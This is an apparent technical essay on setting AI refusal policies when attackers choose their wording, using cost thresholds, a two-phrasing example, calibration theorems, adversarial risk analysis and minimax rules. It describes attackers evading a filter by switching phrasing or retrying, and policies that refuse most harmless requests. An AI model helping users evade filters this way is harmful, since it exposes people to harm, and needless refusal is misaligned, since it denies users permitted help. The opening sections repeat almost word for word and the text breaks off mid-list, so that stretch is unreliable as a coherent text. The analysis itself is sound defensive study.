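# Imprecise probabilities for refusal decisions when adversaries choose the inputs

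## The refusal decision and the attacker who adapts to it

An AI system that answers requests from the public has a *refusal policy*, which sets the probability that it refuses each request. A common design gives every request a *harm score*, the probability that answering it leads to harm, and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The score depends on assumptions about how many senders intend harm and what wording they tend to choose. Anyone who wants a harmful answer and can choose how to word the request (an *attacker*, or adversary in much of the literature) can make those assumptions false.

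Imprecise probability replaces a single assumed probability distribution with a set of distributions. It seems well suited to refusal decisions because nobody knows what attackers will do next, but it is less obvious that it gives better refusal policies.

### Two errors and a threshold

A system can refuse a harmless request, which costs 1, or answer a harmful one, which costs L. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the harm score is p, answering costs pL on average and refusing costs 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p < pL, which rearranges to

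p > 1/(1 + L).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The decision depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so fixing the cost of a false refusal at 1 and letting L vary loses no generality.

The rule will often refuse requests that are probably harmless. In Elkan's example, it can be rational to decline a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. *RISA* (2026), a study of refusals in language models, found that a higher threshold slightly reduced needless refusals but could also let more harm through.

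AI companies reason in roughly this way, usually without the algebra. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks the model to weigh the probability and severity of harm, and never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It also suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, so that each answer works as a policy. It says some tasks deserve a refusal even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Under the threshold rule, L is at least 999 for the first kind of task and at least about a million for the second. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, which puts L below 1.

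L is a judgement, and the share of harmful requests is often a guess. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and found that attaching a blank image made them refuse more harmless requests. It then calculated how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal for the extra caution to be worthwhile. The part of the result that depended on the model varied by a factor of 2.4 across three models, while the part that depended on the share of harmful requests, which the study did not measure, varied by a factor of 100 over the range it considered.

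### A running example

Suppose we know, as a favorable assumption, that one request in 100 is harmful. Requests come in two phrasings, A and B, and harmless users choose B 20% of the time. Let θ be the share of harmful requests that use phrasing B. Past data suggest θ = 0.1.

Out of 10,000 requests, 7,920 are then harmless and in phrasing A, 1,980 harmless and in B, 90 harmful and in A, and 10 harmful and in B. Before the system sees the phrasing, its probability of harm is 1%. This is a *prior* probability. Conditioning on the phrasing gives a *posterior* probability, which is the harm score:

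- for A, 90/8,010, or 1.12%
- for B, 10/1,990, or 0.50%

With L = 150 the threshold is 1/151, or 0.66%, so the policy refuses A and answers B. It refuses 7,920 harmless requests and answers 10 harmful ones, for an expected loss of (7,920 + 10 × 150)/10,000 = 0.942 per request. The policy is harsh on harmless users, four in five of whom get a refusal, but it has the lowest expected loss of the four available.

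| Policy | Expected loss | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse A, answer B | 0.792 + 1.5θ | 0.942 | 2.292 |
| Answer A, refuse B | 0.198 + 1.5(1 − θ) | 1.548 | 0.198 |
| Refuse both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An attacker whose request is refused in phrasing A only has to try phrasing B. If every attacker does this, θ goes to 1 and the loss goes to 2.292, which is much worse than having no filter.

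Being unsure about θ, rather than certain that it is 0.1, doesn't help by itself. The expected loss is linear in θ, so only the average of θ matters for a single request. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that no harmful request uses B, and a 10% chance that they all do, chooses the same policy as someone who is certain that θ is 0.1.

A different average would help, since refusing both phrasings becomes the better policy once the average of θ passes 0.132. If the average starts at 0.1, a 3.6% chance that all the attackers switch to B is enough to raise it past that threshold. A *single prior*, meaning one probability distribution that represents all of the decision maker's uncertainty, can therefore include the attacker. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, makes this distinction between "adversary unaware" and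 "adversary aware" classifiers. The unaware classifier treats its input as if nobody had altered it. The aware one estimates the probability of harm given that somebody may have altered the input, which requires probabilities for the attacker's possible changes.

Those probabilities are hard to obtain. The pioneering model, which Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, gets them by assuming that each side has complete information about the other. It computes the classifier's best rule for clean data, then the attacker's easiest change that flips the verdict, and then adjusts the rule to that change. Gallego Alcalá considers this much knowledge unrealistic in security, and puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs instead. That seems to me to describe the problem correctly, but the defender still has to guess those probabilities.

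## The refusal decision and the attacker who adapts to it

AI systems that answer requests from the public refuse some of them. A *refusal policy* sets the probability that the system refuses each request. A common design gives every request a *harm score*, the probability that answering it leads to harm, and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The score depends on assumptions about how many senders mean harm and what wording they tend to choose. An *attacker* (an adversary in much of the literature) is anyone who wants a harmful answer and can choose how to word the request, which lets them make those assumptions false.

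Imprecise probability replaces a single assumed probability distribution with a set of distributions. It seems suited to refusal decisions because nobody knows what attackers will do next, but it is less clear whether it leads to better refusal policies.

### Two errors and a threshold

A system can refuse a harmless request, which costs 1, or answer a harmful one, which costs L. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the harm score is p, answering costs pL on average and refusing costs 1 − p. Refusing is cheaper when 1 − p < pL, which rearranges to

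p > 1/(1 + L).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The decision depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so we can fix the cost of a false refusal at 1 and let L vary without losing generality.

The rule will often refuse requests that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment, which a bank can rationally decline even though it is most likely legitimate. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. *RISA* (2026), a study of refusals in language models, found that a higher threshold slightly reduced needless refusals but could also let more harm through.

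*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, takes roughly this approach without the algebra. It asks the model to weigh the probability and severity of harm, and never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. It also suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them, so that each answer works as a policy. On this view, some tasks deserve a refusal even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. Under the threshold rule, those tasks have an L of at least 999 or about a million, respectively. Other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, which puts L below 1.

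L is a judgement, and the share of harmful requests is often a guess. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that models that take both images and text refused harmless requests more often when a plain white, grey or black image was attached. It then calculated how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal to justify the extra caution. The part of this threshold that depended on the model varied by a factor of 2.4 across three models, while the part that depended on the share of harmful requests, which the study did not measure, varied by a factor of 100 over the range it considered.

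### A running example

Suppose the operator knows that one request in 100 is harmful, which is a generous assumption. Requests come in two phrasings, A and B, and harmless users choose B 20% of the time. Let θ be the share of harmful requests that use phrasing B. Past data suggest θ = 0.1.

Out of 10,000 requests, 7,920 are then harmless and in phrasing A, 1,980 harmless and in B, 90 harmful and in A, and 10 harmful and in B. Before the system receives the phrasing, the probability of harm is 1%. This is a *prior* probability. Conditioning on the phrasing gives a *posterior* probability, which is the harm score:

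- for A, 90/8,010, or 1.12%
- for B, 10/1,990, or 0.50%

With L = 150 the threshold is 1/151, or 0.66%, so the policy refuses A and answers B. It turns away 7,920 harmless requests and answers 10 harmful ones, for an expected loss of (7,920 + 10 × 150)/10,000 = 0.942 per request. It refuses four in five harmless users, but none of the alternatives has a lower expected loss when L = 150.

| Policy | Expected loss | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 |
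| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer both | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse A, answer B | 0.792 + 1.5θ | 0.942 | 2.292 |
| Answer A, refuse B | 0.198 + 1.5(1 − θ) | 1.548 | 0.198 |
| Refuse both | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An attacker refused in phrasing A only has to try phrasing B. If every attacker switches, θ goes to 1 and the loss goes to 2.292, which is much worse than having no filter.

Being unsure about θ, instead of certain that it was 0.1, would not have helped by itself. The expected loss is linear in θ, so for a single request only the average of θ matters. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that no harmful request uses B, and a 10% chance that they all do, chooses the same policy as someone who is sure that θ is 0.1.

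Refusing both phrasings becomes the better policy once the average of θ passes 0.132. Starting from 0.1, a 3.6% chance that all the attackers switch to B is enough to raise it that far. A *single prior*, meaning one probability distribution that represents all of the decision maker's uncertainty, can therefore account for the attacker. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguishes "adversary unaware" from "adversary aware" classifiers. An unaware classifier scores the input as if nobody had altered it. Four standard spam filters lost 12 to 28 points of accuracy this way. An aware classifier allows for alterations when it computes the score, which requires probabilities for what the attacker might do.

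Those probabilities are hard to obtain. Dalvi and colleagues' pioneering 2004 model gets them by assuming that each side knows everything about the other. The defender computes the best rule for clean data, the attacker finds the easiest change that flips the verdict, and the defender then recomputes the rule to allow for that change. Gallego Alcalá considers so much shared knowledge unrealistic in security and instead puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, which is more believable but still requires someone to supply the 3.6%.

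### Chance, drift and response

The estimate θ = 0.1 can fail for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

One is chance. If the past data contain 100 harmful requests, 10 of them in phrasing B, the estimate of θ is 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.03. An error of that size would bring θ nearly to 0.132, so the single-prior policy is fragile even without an attacker. More data fix this, because with 10,000 harmful requests the standard error falls to 0.003.

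Another is drift that would have happened under any policy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such changes exogenous, citing population ageing as an example. Suppose the share of harmful requests doubles to 2% while everyone's wording stays the same. The score for B rises to 1.01%, and the system should now refuse both phrasings. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores in this situation, which assumes that the mix of inputs within each class has not changed. Such drift can be fast and hard to track, but correcting for it doesn't cause more drift.

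The attackers' move from A to B breaks Elkan's assumption, since θ *is* the mix of inputs within the harmful class. It is also a response to the policy. Researchers in a field known as performative prediction study changes of this sort, and write D(π) for the distribution of data that a system meets after its operator deploys policy π. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine response and drift in one formula. At time t the data come from

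D_t(π) = (1 − α_t) D(π) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is the part that changes for outside reasons and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its weight. Real traffic is presumably a mixture too. Most people who send requests to a chatbot have no idea what its refusal policy is.

People can adapt to a policy without bad intent. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) notes that people tend to adapt to published decision rules to get the decision they want. Keeping the rule secret may not prevent this, because people can adapt without direct access to the model (*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, 2025). The running example has the harsher structure of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), where an attacker produces all the harmful-class data and the defender weighs detection against false alarms.

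An operator who monitors only the inputs could also easily miss the switch. When every attacker moves to phrasing B, its share of all requests rises from 19.9% to 20.8%, while the probability of harm given B rises from 0.50% to 4.8%. In the usual terminology, there is very little *covariate shift* (a change in the inputs) and a great deal of *concept shift* (a change in what the inputs indicate).

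Suppose the operator finds out and retrains. With θ = 1 in the new data, the best policy is to answer A and refuse B, at an expected loss of 0.198. The attackers go back to A, and the actual loss is 1.698. The operator retrains again, with θ = 0, and goes back to refusing A and answering B. The attackers return to B, and the loss is 2.292. The average loss over this cycle is 1.995, about twice the loss from refusing everything, even though the operator always picks the best policy for the latest data.

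The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general version of this problem, in which each retrained model soon needs retraining again. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining keeps up if the outside drift is slow and the data respond smoothly, and not too strongly, to changes in the model (along with some conditions on the loss). The attackers in the example don't respond smoothly, because all of the harmful requests move once the score for a phrasing crosses the threshold.

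This also complicates Anthropic's exercise with the 1,000 users, which works well when the users would send the same message however the model answers. If some of them are attackers, the model's answer affects who sends the message.

### A set in place of a number

Suppose now that the operator won't commit to a value of θ, or to a distribution over its values, and says only that θ lies between 0.05 and 0.40. Each value in this interval gives one distribution of requests, and together these distributions form a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions that the decision maker regards as admissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. When evidence arrives, every member updates in the ordinary way. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest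 probability any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest.

All members agree that 1% of requests are harmful, so before the phrasing arrives the lower and upper probabilities of harm are both 1%. Afterwards they come apart:

- for A, the harm score lies between 0.75% and 1.19%
- for B, it lies between 0.25% and 1.98%

The whole interval for A is above the threshold of 0.66%, so every member of the committee would refuse A. They disagree about B, so the threshold rule doesn't decide it. If θ could be anything from 0 to 1, the rule wouldn't decide A either. The decision maker needs a further rule, such as minimising the worst expected loss over the set. There are several such rules, and they sometimes lead to different decisions.

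The intervals also don't show how the scores for A and B are related. The score for A is highest when θ = 0.05, where the score for B is lowest, so a policy that guarded against 1.19% and 1.98% at the same time would be preparing for a combination that occurs under no member of the set. The set therefore contains more information than the intervals, which is why the encyclopedia warns against treating lower and upper probabilities as a full account of the belief.

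A standard complaint about credal sets is that their exact boundaries are hard to justify, such as why a bound should be 0.40 and not 0.45. An operator who can't justify θ = 0.1 may not be able to justify the ends of an interval either, though a wide interval commits the operator to less.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the classic argument for using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices make sense for someone who uses a set of distributions and has some aversion to unknown odds.

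The encyclopedia reports a 2009 reply by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think people make these choices because they act as if someone could manipulate the odds. A stranger who offers you a bet may well know something you don't. A game with precise probabilities can model that suspicion without a credal set.

The suspicion is probably misplaced for an urn in a laboratory but correct for a refusal policy, which is why the dispute matters here. If precise probabilities plus a model of the attacker are enough, the single-prior policy's only fault was a bad prior. One question, then, is whether scoring requests with a single prior is still coherent when the policy itself affects where the requests come from. Coherent here means that the policy's choices never add up to a needless loss. The other, practical question is whether some other rule loses less than 2.292 when the attackers adapt, and how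 much more it loses when they don't.

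## What the coherence theorems promise, and what they leave open, against an adversary

Scoring requests with a single prior is still coherent when attackers choose the inputs. The operator who assumed θ = 0.1, answered phrasing B and lost 2.292 per request was coherent. Coherence requires only that an operator's probabilities be consistent with one another, so the operator can believe almost anything about attackers.

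### What coherence requires

Bruno de Finetti defined probabilities through bets. In his definition, as given in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), your probability for an event is π if you regard as fair a bet that returns c(1 − π) when the event happens and −cπ when it doesn't. Someone else picks the stake c and can make it negative, which puts you on the other side of the bet. A *Dutch book* is a combination of such bets that loses money whatever happens, and you are coherent if nobody can make one against you. De Finetti proved that you are coherent exactly when your probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and obey the other usual laws, such as adding up over events that exclude each other. Adding bets that are called off unless some condition holds gives the rule for conditional probabilities, which produced the harm scores for A and B.

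Suppose every request is in either phrasing A or phrasing B, and the operator thinks there is a 2% chance that the next request is harmful, a 0.9% chance that it is harmful and in A, and a 0.1% chance that it is harmful and in B. The operator would pay $2 for a bet that returns $100 if the request is harmful, and would sell $100 bets on the two more specific events for $0.90 and $0.10. If the request is harmful, the operator collects $100 and pays out $100. If it is harmless, none of the bets pays out. Either way, the operator loses $1, because the bet it bought cost $2 and the two it sold brought in only $1.

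Changing 2% to 1% removes the Dutch book, but so does keeping 2% and raising the other two numbers, or deciding that all harmful requests come in phrasing B. Every value of θ from 0 to 1 is coherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, describes someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and on no even-numbered ones. That person is coherent but will probably be proved wrong within days.

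Leonard Savage's representation theorem, from 1954, starts from choices instead of bets. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they choose as if they were maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. One axiom requires a complete ranking of the acts. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the choice between two acts to ignore any states in which they have the same consequences. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow. An operator who decides with a credal set gives up one of these two axioms, and which one depends on the decision rule.

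Savage's setup also needs states that don't depend on which act you choose. The share θ doesn't qualify if attackers change their phrasing in response to the policy. The repair is to let the state describe how attackers would respond to each policy:

| Policy | Attackers ignore the policy (θ = 0.1) | Attackers use a phrasing that gets answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer both | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuse A, answer B | 0.942 | 2.292 |
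| Answer A, refuse B | 1.548 | 1.698 |
| Refuse both | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The theorem applies again. An operator should refuse everything if it thinks the attackers have more than a 3.6% chance of being adaptive, by the same calculation as in the running example. An operator who puts that chance at zero is equally coherent and should answer B.

The retraining cycle is not a Dutch book, though it resembles one. A Dutch book guarantees a loss whatever the attackers do. If the attackers had not changed their behavior after the first retraining, the loss would have been 0.198.

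### Calibration and an opponent who knows the score

Coherence might still be valuable if coherent scores tended to match the facts. The threshold rule's cutoff of 0.66% only makes sense if requests that score 0.50% lead to harm about 0.50% of the time, a property known as *calibration*. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, point out that calibration also lets one team produce the forecasts and another choose the cutoff based on how bad each kind of error is, without either having to understand the other's work.

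Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. The forecaster gives a probability each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. A critic selects a test set of days by any rule that uses only information available before each outcome, such as "all days on which the forecast was close to 30%". If the test set is infinite, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the average forecast and the actual frequency over those days will converge.

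Dawid's proof starts from the fact that a forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error therefore has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. Dawid divides each error by the number of test days so far and adds up the results. The variance of this sum stays below a fixed bound however long the test runs, so the sum converges, which implies that the average error goes to zero.

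All the probabilities in this argument are the forecaster's own. A coherent forecaster therefore has to dismiss the possibility of lasting miscalibration, in Dawid's words, "however strong the evidence against him might be". Even correcting past scores to match the observed frequencies is incoherent, because the forecaster had already taken the past into account. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence in the theory's universal applicability. Kadane was less troubled because the theorem concerns an infinite future, so no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it.

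Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its makers never regarded it as infallible and can change it when its predictions go wrong. The same is true of a refusal filter, so its operator can recalibrate it without embarrassment. But Dawid also warned that recalibrated forecasts are not guaranteed to do better, and against attackers they may not. In the retraining cycle, requests that the filter scored at zero led to harm 2% of the time, while those it scored above the threshold never did.

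Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent person who learns every previous outcome always expects to be calibrated, but that someone without this feedback may not. An operator rarely learns what would have happened if the system had answered a request that it refused. So even a coherent forecaster may not expect to be calibrated when its probabilities are used to decide refusals.

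Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled this in a single page by constructing an opponent out of the forecaster's own probabilities. When the forecast is x, the opponent makes the event happen with probability

- x + 1/2, if x is at most 1/2
- 1 − x, if x is above 1/2.

The frequency of harm never equals the harm score. When the score is 0.5%, harm follows 50.5% of the time, and when it is 90%, harm follows 10% of the time.

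In a simpler version, harm occurs exactly when the score is below one half. Every low score is then followed by harm and no high score is, so any deterministic forecasting method, however sophisticated, fails on the sequence it helps to create. The opponent only needs to know the method's output to choose the opposite outcome. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits this version to Oakes and to Dawid's published reply.

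Attackers can use a version of this strategy by sending harmful requests only where the score is below the refusal threshold. They don't need to know the score, because they can try a request and see whether it is refused. They are weaker than Oakes's opponent because they control only the harmful requests, and most traffic comes from other people. In the running example, attackers who move to B can't make every request there harmful, but they raise the frequency of harm in B to 4.8%, against a score of 0.50%, and lower it in A to zero, against a score of 1.12%. Both errors go in the same direction as in Oakes's construction, and the error in B is enough to make the decision wrong.

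Belot shows that, in a topological sense, such sequences are typical and the sequences on which a given method is calibrated are the exceptions. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of outcomes to a sequence. However the other player moves, the player who wants to spoil the forecasts can keep choosing the opposite of what the forecast suggests until the average error is large again. This works even though the spoiler controls only some stretches, provided that each stretch is long enough to outweigh the history. Yet every Bayesian forecaster gives the set of bad sequences probability zero. Belot sees no special problem here for a pragmatic statistician, only for people who think that rationality requires this kind of certainty. His result doesn't show how often forecasts fail on real sequences, and for refusal policies the better reason to worry is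 that somebody profits when they do.

### What randomising restores

An opponent can always defeat a forecaster who isn't allowed to randomise. Foster and Vohra (1998) show in *Asymptotic Calibration* that drawing each forecast at random can bring the forecasts and the frequencies as close together as desired, on any sequence.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) treats forecasting as a zero-sum game between a forecaster and an opponent. The forecaster picks from the grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1, and incurs a penalty equal to the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, even a random one, the forecaster could work out the true probability of harm each time, round it to the grid, and keep the expected penalty below 1/k over a long enough run. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, going first in such a game is no disadvantage to a player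 who can randomise. So a single randomised method must exist that achieves the same bound against every opponent, without any announcement.

The opponent may know the method, the full history and the distribution from which the forecaster will draw, but must choose today's outcome without seeing today's draw. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if the opponent sees the forecast first, because the old strategy of doing the reverse works again.

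The random score stays hidden from an attacker if the system draws a new one after each request arrives. If the system instead draws one score for each wording and reuses it, an attacker can test a wording with a harmless question and then use it for a harmful one. Retrying doesn't break the guarantee when the draws are fresh, because each attempt counts as a new request. But calibration is measured over requests, and the operator probably cares more about how many attackers eventually succeed. If the draw lets a request through one time in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

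Foster and Hart offer a guarantee that holds even when the opponent sees the forecast. They relax calibration by smoothly blending nearby forecasts, so that 69.9% and 70% no longer count as separate cases. A deterministic method can then achieve it by making today's error offset past errors, so that the track record can essentially only improve. They suggest "backcasting" as a more accurate name than forecasting. The weaker guarantee suits decisions that change gradually with the forecast. It doesn't suit a refusal policy with a sharp cutoff, which treats requests just below and just above the cutoff in opposite ways. The operator would have to raise the probability of refusal gradually around the cutoff. Foster and Hart think randomising there does little harm, because the two actions have nearly equal expected losses.

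A forecaster can also easily be calibrated without knowing anything. If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, while a much more useful forecast that alternates between 10% and 90% is not. Foster and Vohra report a general theorem by Sandroni that if a test finishes in finite time and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, it will also pass some randomising forecaster who knows nothing about them.

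The running example also has an ignorant forecaster, who ignores the phrasing and gives every request a score of 1%. This score is calibrated whatever the attackers do, because they can change their wording but not their share of the traffic. Since 1% is above the threshold of 0.66%, the operator refuses everything and loses 0.99. So calibration can protect the operator here, but only if the forecaster ignores the phrasing, which is the information the operator needs to serve anyone.

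### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can fairly object that the failed policy conditioned on too little. The operator computed the probability of harm given phrasing B, but also knew that someone sent the request for a purpose and may have chosen the words because they expected them to work. Coherent reasoning uses all of the evidence, including the fact that a person chose the wording. A request that uses exactly the wording the filter is known to let through deserves more suspicion than past word counts suggest.

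*Adversarial risk analysis* turns this reply into a method. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) start with two things an attack-unaware classifier already has, the share of each class and how often each class produces each input when nobody interferes. They add the probability that an attacker who starts with a malicious input x will change it into the observed input x′. The classifier then sums over every x that could have led to x′. They assume that innocent senders don't change their inputs.

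Suppose, for the running example, that 90% of attackers would naturally use phrasing A, and let s be the probability that one of them switches to B. Then

θ = 0.1 + 0.9s.

The unaware classifier sets s = 0 without ever considering it.

The defender estimates s by analysing the attacker's decision. An attacker switches if the expected gain from a better chance of an answer exceeds the trouble of rewording. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values an answer, how much trouble rewording is, or what the attacker believes about the filter, so they put a probability distribution on each. A computer draws thousands of hypothetical attackers from these distributions and works out each one's best choice. The fraction who switch is the estimate of s. If 36 out of 1,000 switch, the operator should refuse everything.

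Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended the method to classifiers that output only class probabilities, which includes most neural networks. Their classifier estimates what the input might have been before an attacker changed it. It generates ordinary inputs, simulates an attack on each, and keeps those whose attacked versions resemble the observed input. It then averages its predictions over the ordinary inputs it kept. They tested this on altered malware.

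Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attacking a spam filter that did not account for an adversary raised missed spam from 19% to 50% but left false alarms unchanged.

An older dispute concerns where probabilities for an opponent's move should come from. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should treat the opponent's move like any other uncertain event, by forming a subjective distribution over it and maximising expected utility. On this view, much of game theory's search for "solution concepts" (rules that pick out the rational outcome of a game, such as Nash equilibrium) confuses advice on how to play with predictions of how people do play. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium*, credits them with observing that players can all be rational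 in this sense without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be, this limits what they can reasonably believe about each other's moves. He added that game theory can still help in forming sensible expectations when the players are less than fully rational.

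Harsanyi objects that coherence allows priors that a sensible person would exclude, so he didn't need to show that Kadane and Larkey's player is incoherent. The prior θ = 0.1 seems a good example, since it requires attackers to keep using a phrasing that the system always refuses. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) objects that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes an opponent who always does the most damaging thing, when real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating. That is surely true of many people who try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. But when 3.6% is enough to change the decision, an operator would need to be very confident that the attackers are lazy before continuing to answer B.

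### How far the reasoning has to go

The difficulty with the Bayesian reply is that s and the policy depend on each other. The table of responses avoids this because its attackers can see which phrasing gets answers. In practice, attackers often have to guess, and the operator then has to guess what they will guess. Naveiro and colleagues run into this problem when they model the attacker's beliefs about the classifier. Those beliefs should include what the attacker thinks the classifier expects the attacker to do, and so on without end.

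Banks and colleagues discuss stopping at a fixed depth, an approach called level-k thinking. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. They cite evidence that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. In the running example this goes as follows:

- Level-0 attackers ignore the filter, so θ = 0.1, and the level-1 operator refuses A and answers B.
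- Level-2 attackers reply to that operator by moving to B, and the level-3 operator answers A and refuses B.
- Level-4 attackers move back to A, and the level-5 operator again refuses A and answers B.

Thinking more steps ahead doesn't help the operator, because imagining the retraining cycle leads to one of two policies, and each fails against attackers who think one step further. An operator who is unsure about the attackers' level does better. With equal probabilities for levels 0, 2 and 4, the mean of θ is 0.367, and the best policy is to refuse everything.

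Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping where information runs out and using a non-informative prior there, but this can also go wrong. If the operator stops at once and treats all values of s as equally likely, the mean of θ is 0.55. The operator then expects more than half of the attackers to be in B, even though the prior was meant to express ignorance. The best policy under this prior is to answer A and refuse B, at an expected loss of 0.873. When the attackers notice and use A, the loss is 1.698.

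The alternative to stopping is to look for a fixed point, meaning a value of θ that leads to a policy that attackers would respond to with that same θ. Banks and colleagues describe a "mirror equilibrium" approach that imposes such a consistency condition on the analyst's beliefs. No fixed point exists for Oakes's opponent, because no forecast x equals the probability with which the opponent replies to x. So even perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy doesn't help a forecaster who has to announce a single number.

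The refusal problem does have consistent priors, which are the values of θ between 0.132 and 0.472. If θ is below that range, the operator answers B, so attackers switch to B and θ goes to 1. If θ is above it, the operator answers A, and θ goes to 0. The values in between are consistent only because the operator refuses both phrasings, which leaves attackers no reason to prefer one to the other. But attackers also have no particular reason to choose a θ in the range, so the fixed point is a weak prediction of what they will do.

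Kadane's comment on Dawid raises the more practical worry that a complete prior must specify in advance how the forecaster would respond to every future discovery that might matter. He considered this beyond human capability even for weather. For a refusal policy, those discoveries would include every trick that attackers have yet to invent.

### The least favourable prior

Abraham Wald connected the Bayesian and minimax approaches in the 1940s. Suppose a decision problem has finitely many states and policies, and the decision maker can randomise. Then the lowest worst-case loss that any policy can guarantee equals the highest expected loss, across all priors, for a decision maker who knows the prior and plays the best reply to it. A prior that gives this highest loss is a *least favourable prior*, and the minimax policy is a best reply to it. This equality rests on the same minimax theorem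 that Foster and Vohra used for calibration. Wald's results extend to infinite problems under technical conditions.

In the running example, refusing everything loses 0.99 for every θ, so it guarantees a loss of at most 0.99. Under a prior where the mean of θ is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.242 for refusing only A, 1.248 for refusing only B, 1.5 for answering both, and 0.99 for refusing both. Randomising among the four gives a weighted average of these losses, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 0.99. The same holds for any prior whose mean lies between 0.132 and 0.472. All of these priors are least favourable, and refusing everything is both the Bayes policy and the minimax policy.

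You couldn't tell from an operator's refusals whether they had estimated θ at 0.3 or had no estimate and were guarding against the worst case. Either operator would be coherent in this problem, as was the one who used 0.1. The dispute between single-prior scoring and minimax is therefore about how to choose the prior. Foster and Hart make a similar point about statistics in general, that Bayesian methods lose much of their appeal when the prior is wrong and that minimax protection may then be preferable.

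A least favourable prior is strange as a belief, however, because it depends on how bad the operator judges each kind of error to be. If the operator decided that a harmful answer was 110 times as bad as a false refusal, instead of 150 times, the range would shrink to between 0.18 and 0.28. An operator who used θ = 0.15 as the least favourable prior would then have to change it without having learned anything new about attackers. Harsanyi could reply that attackers who reason about the operator should take those judgements into account, so their behaviour would depend on L, but this requires attackers to know L or to act as if they did.

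## Rules for deciding with a set of probabilities, compared on one problem

An operator who won't commit to a single value of θ still has to decide how to handle the next request. Suppose this operator has no idea which phrasing attackers will use, so θ could be anything from 0 to 1. The rest of the running example stays the same, including L = 150. Of five well-known rules for this situation, one leads to refusing everything, another leads to refusing all of B and about 60% of A, and the other three leave most of the decision open.

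### The five rules

Let M be the credal set, and let E_p(d) be the expected loss of policy d under a distribution p in M. In the running example, each p corresponds to a value of θ.

- *Minimax over the set* (also called Γ-minimax): choose the policy with the smallest worst expected loss, max_p E_p(d).
- *Minimax regret*: the regret of d under p is E_p(d) − min_e E_p(e), or how much worse d does than the best policy for that p. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
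- *E-admissibility*: keep d if there is at least one p in M under which no other policy has a lower expected loss.
- *Maximality*: drop d if some other policy e has E_p(e) < E_p(d) for every p in M.
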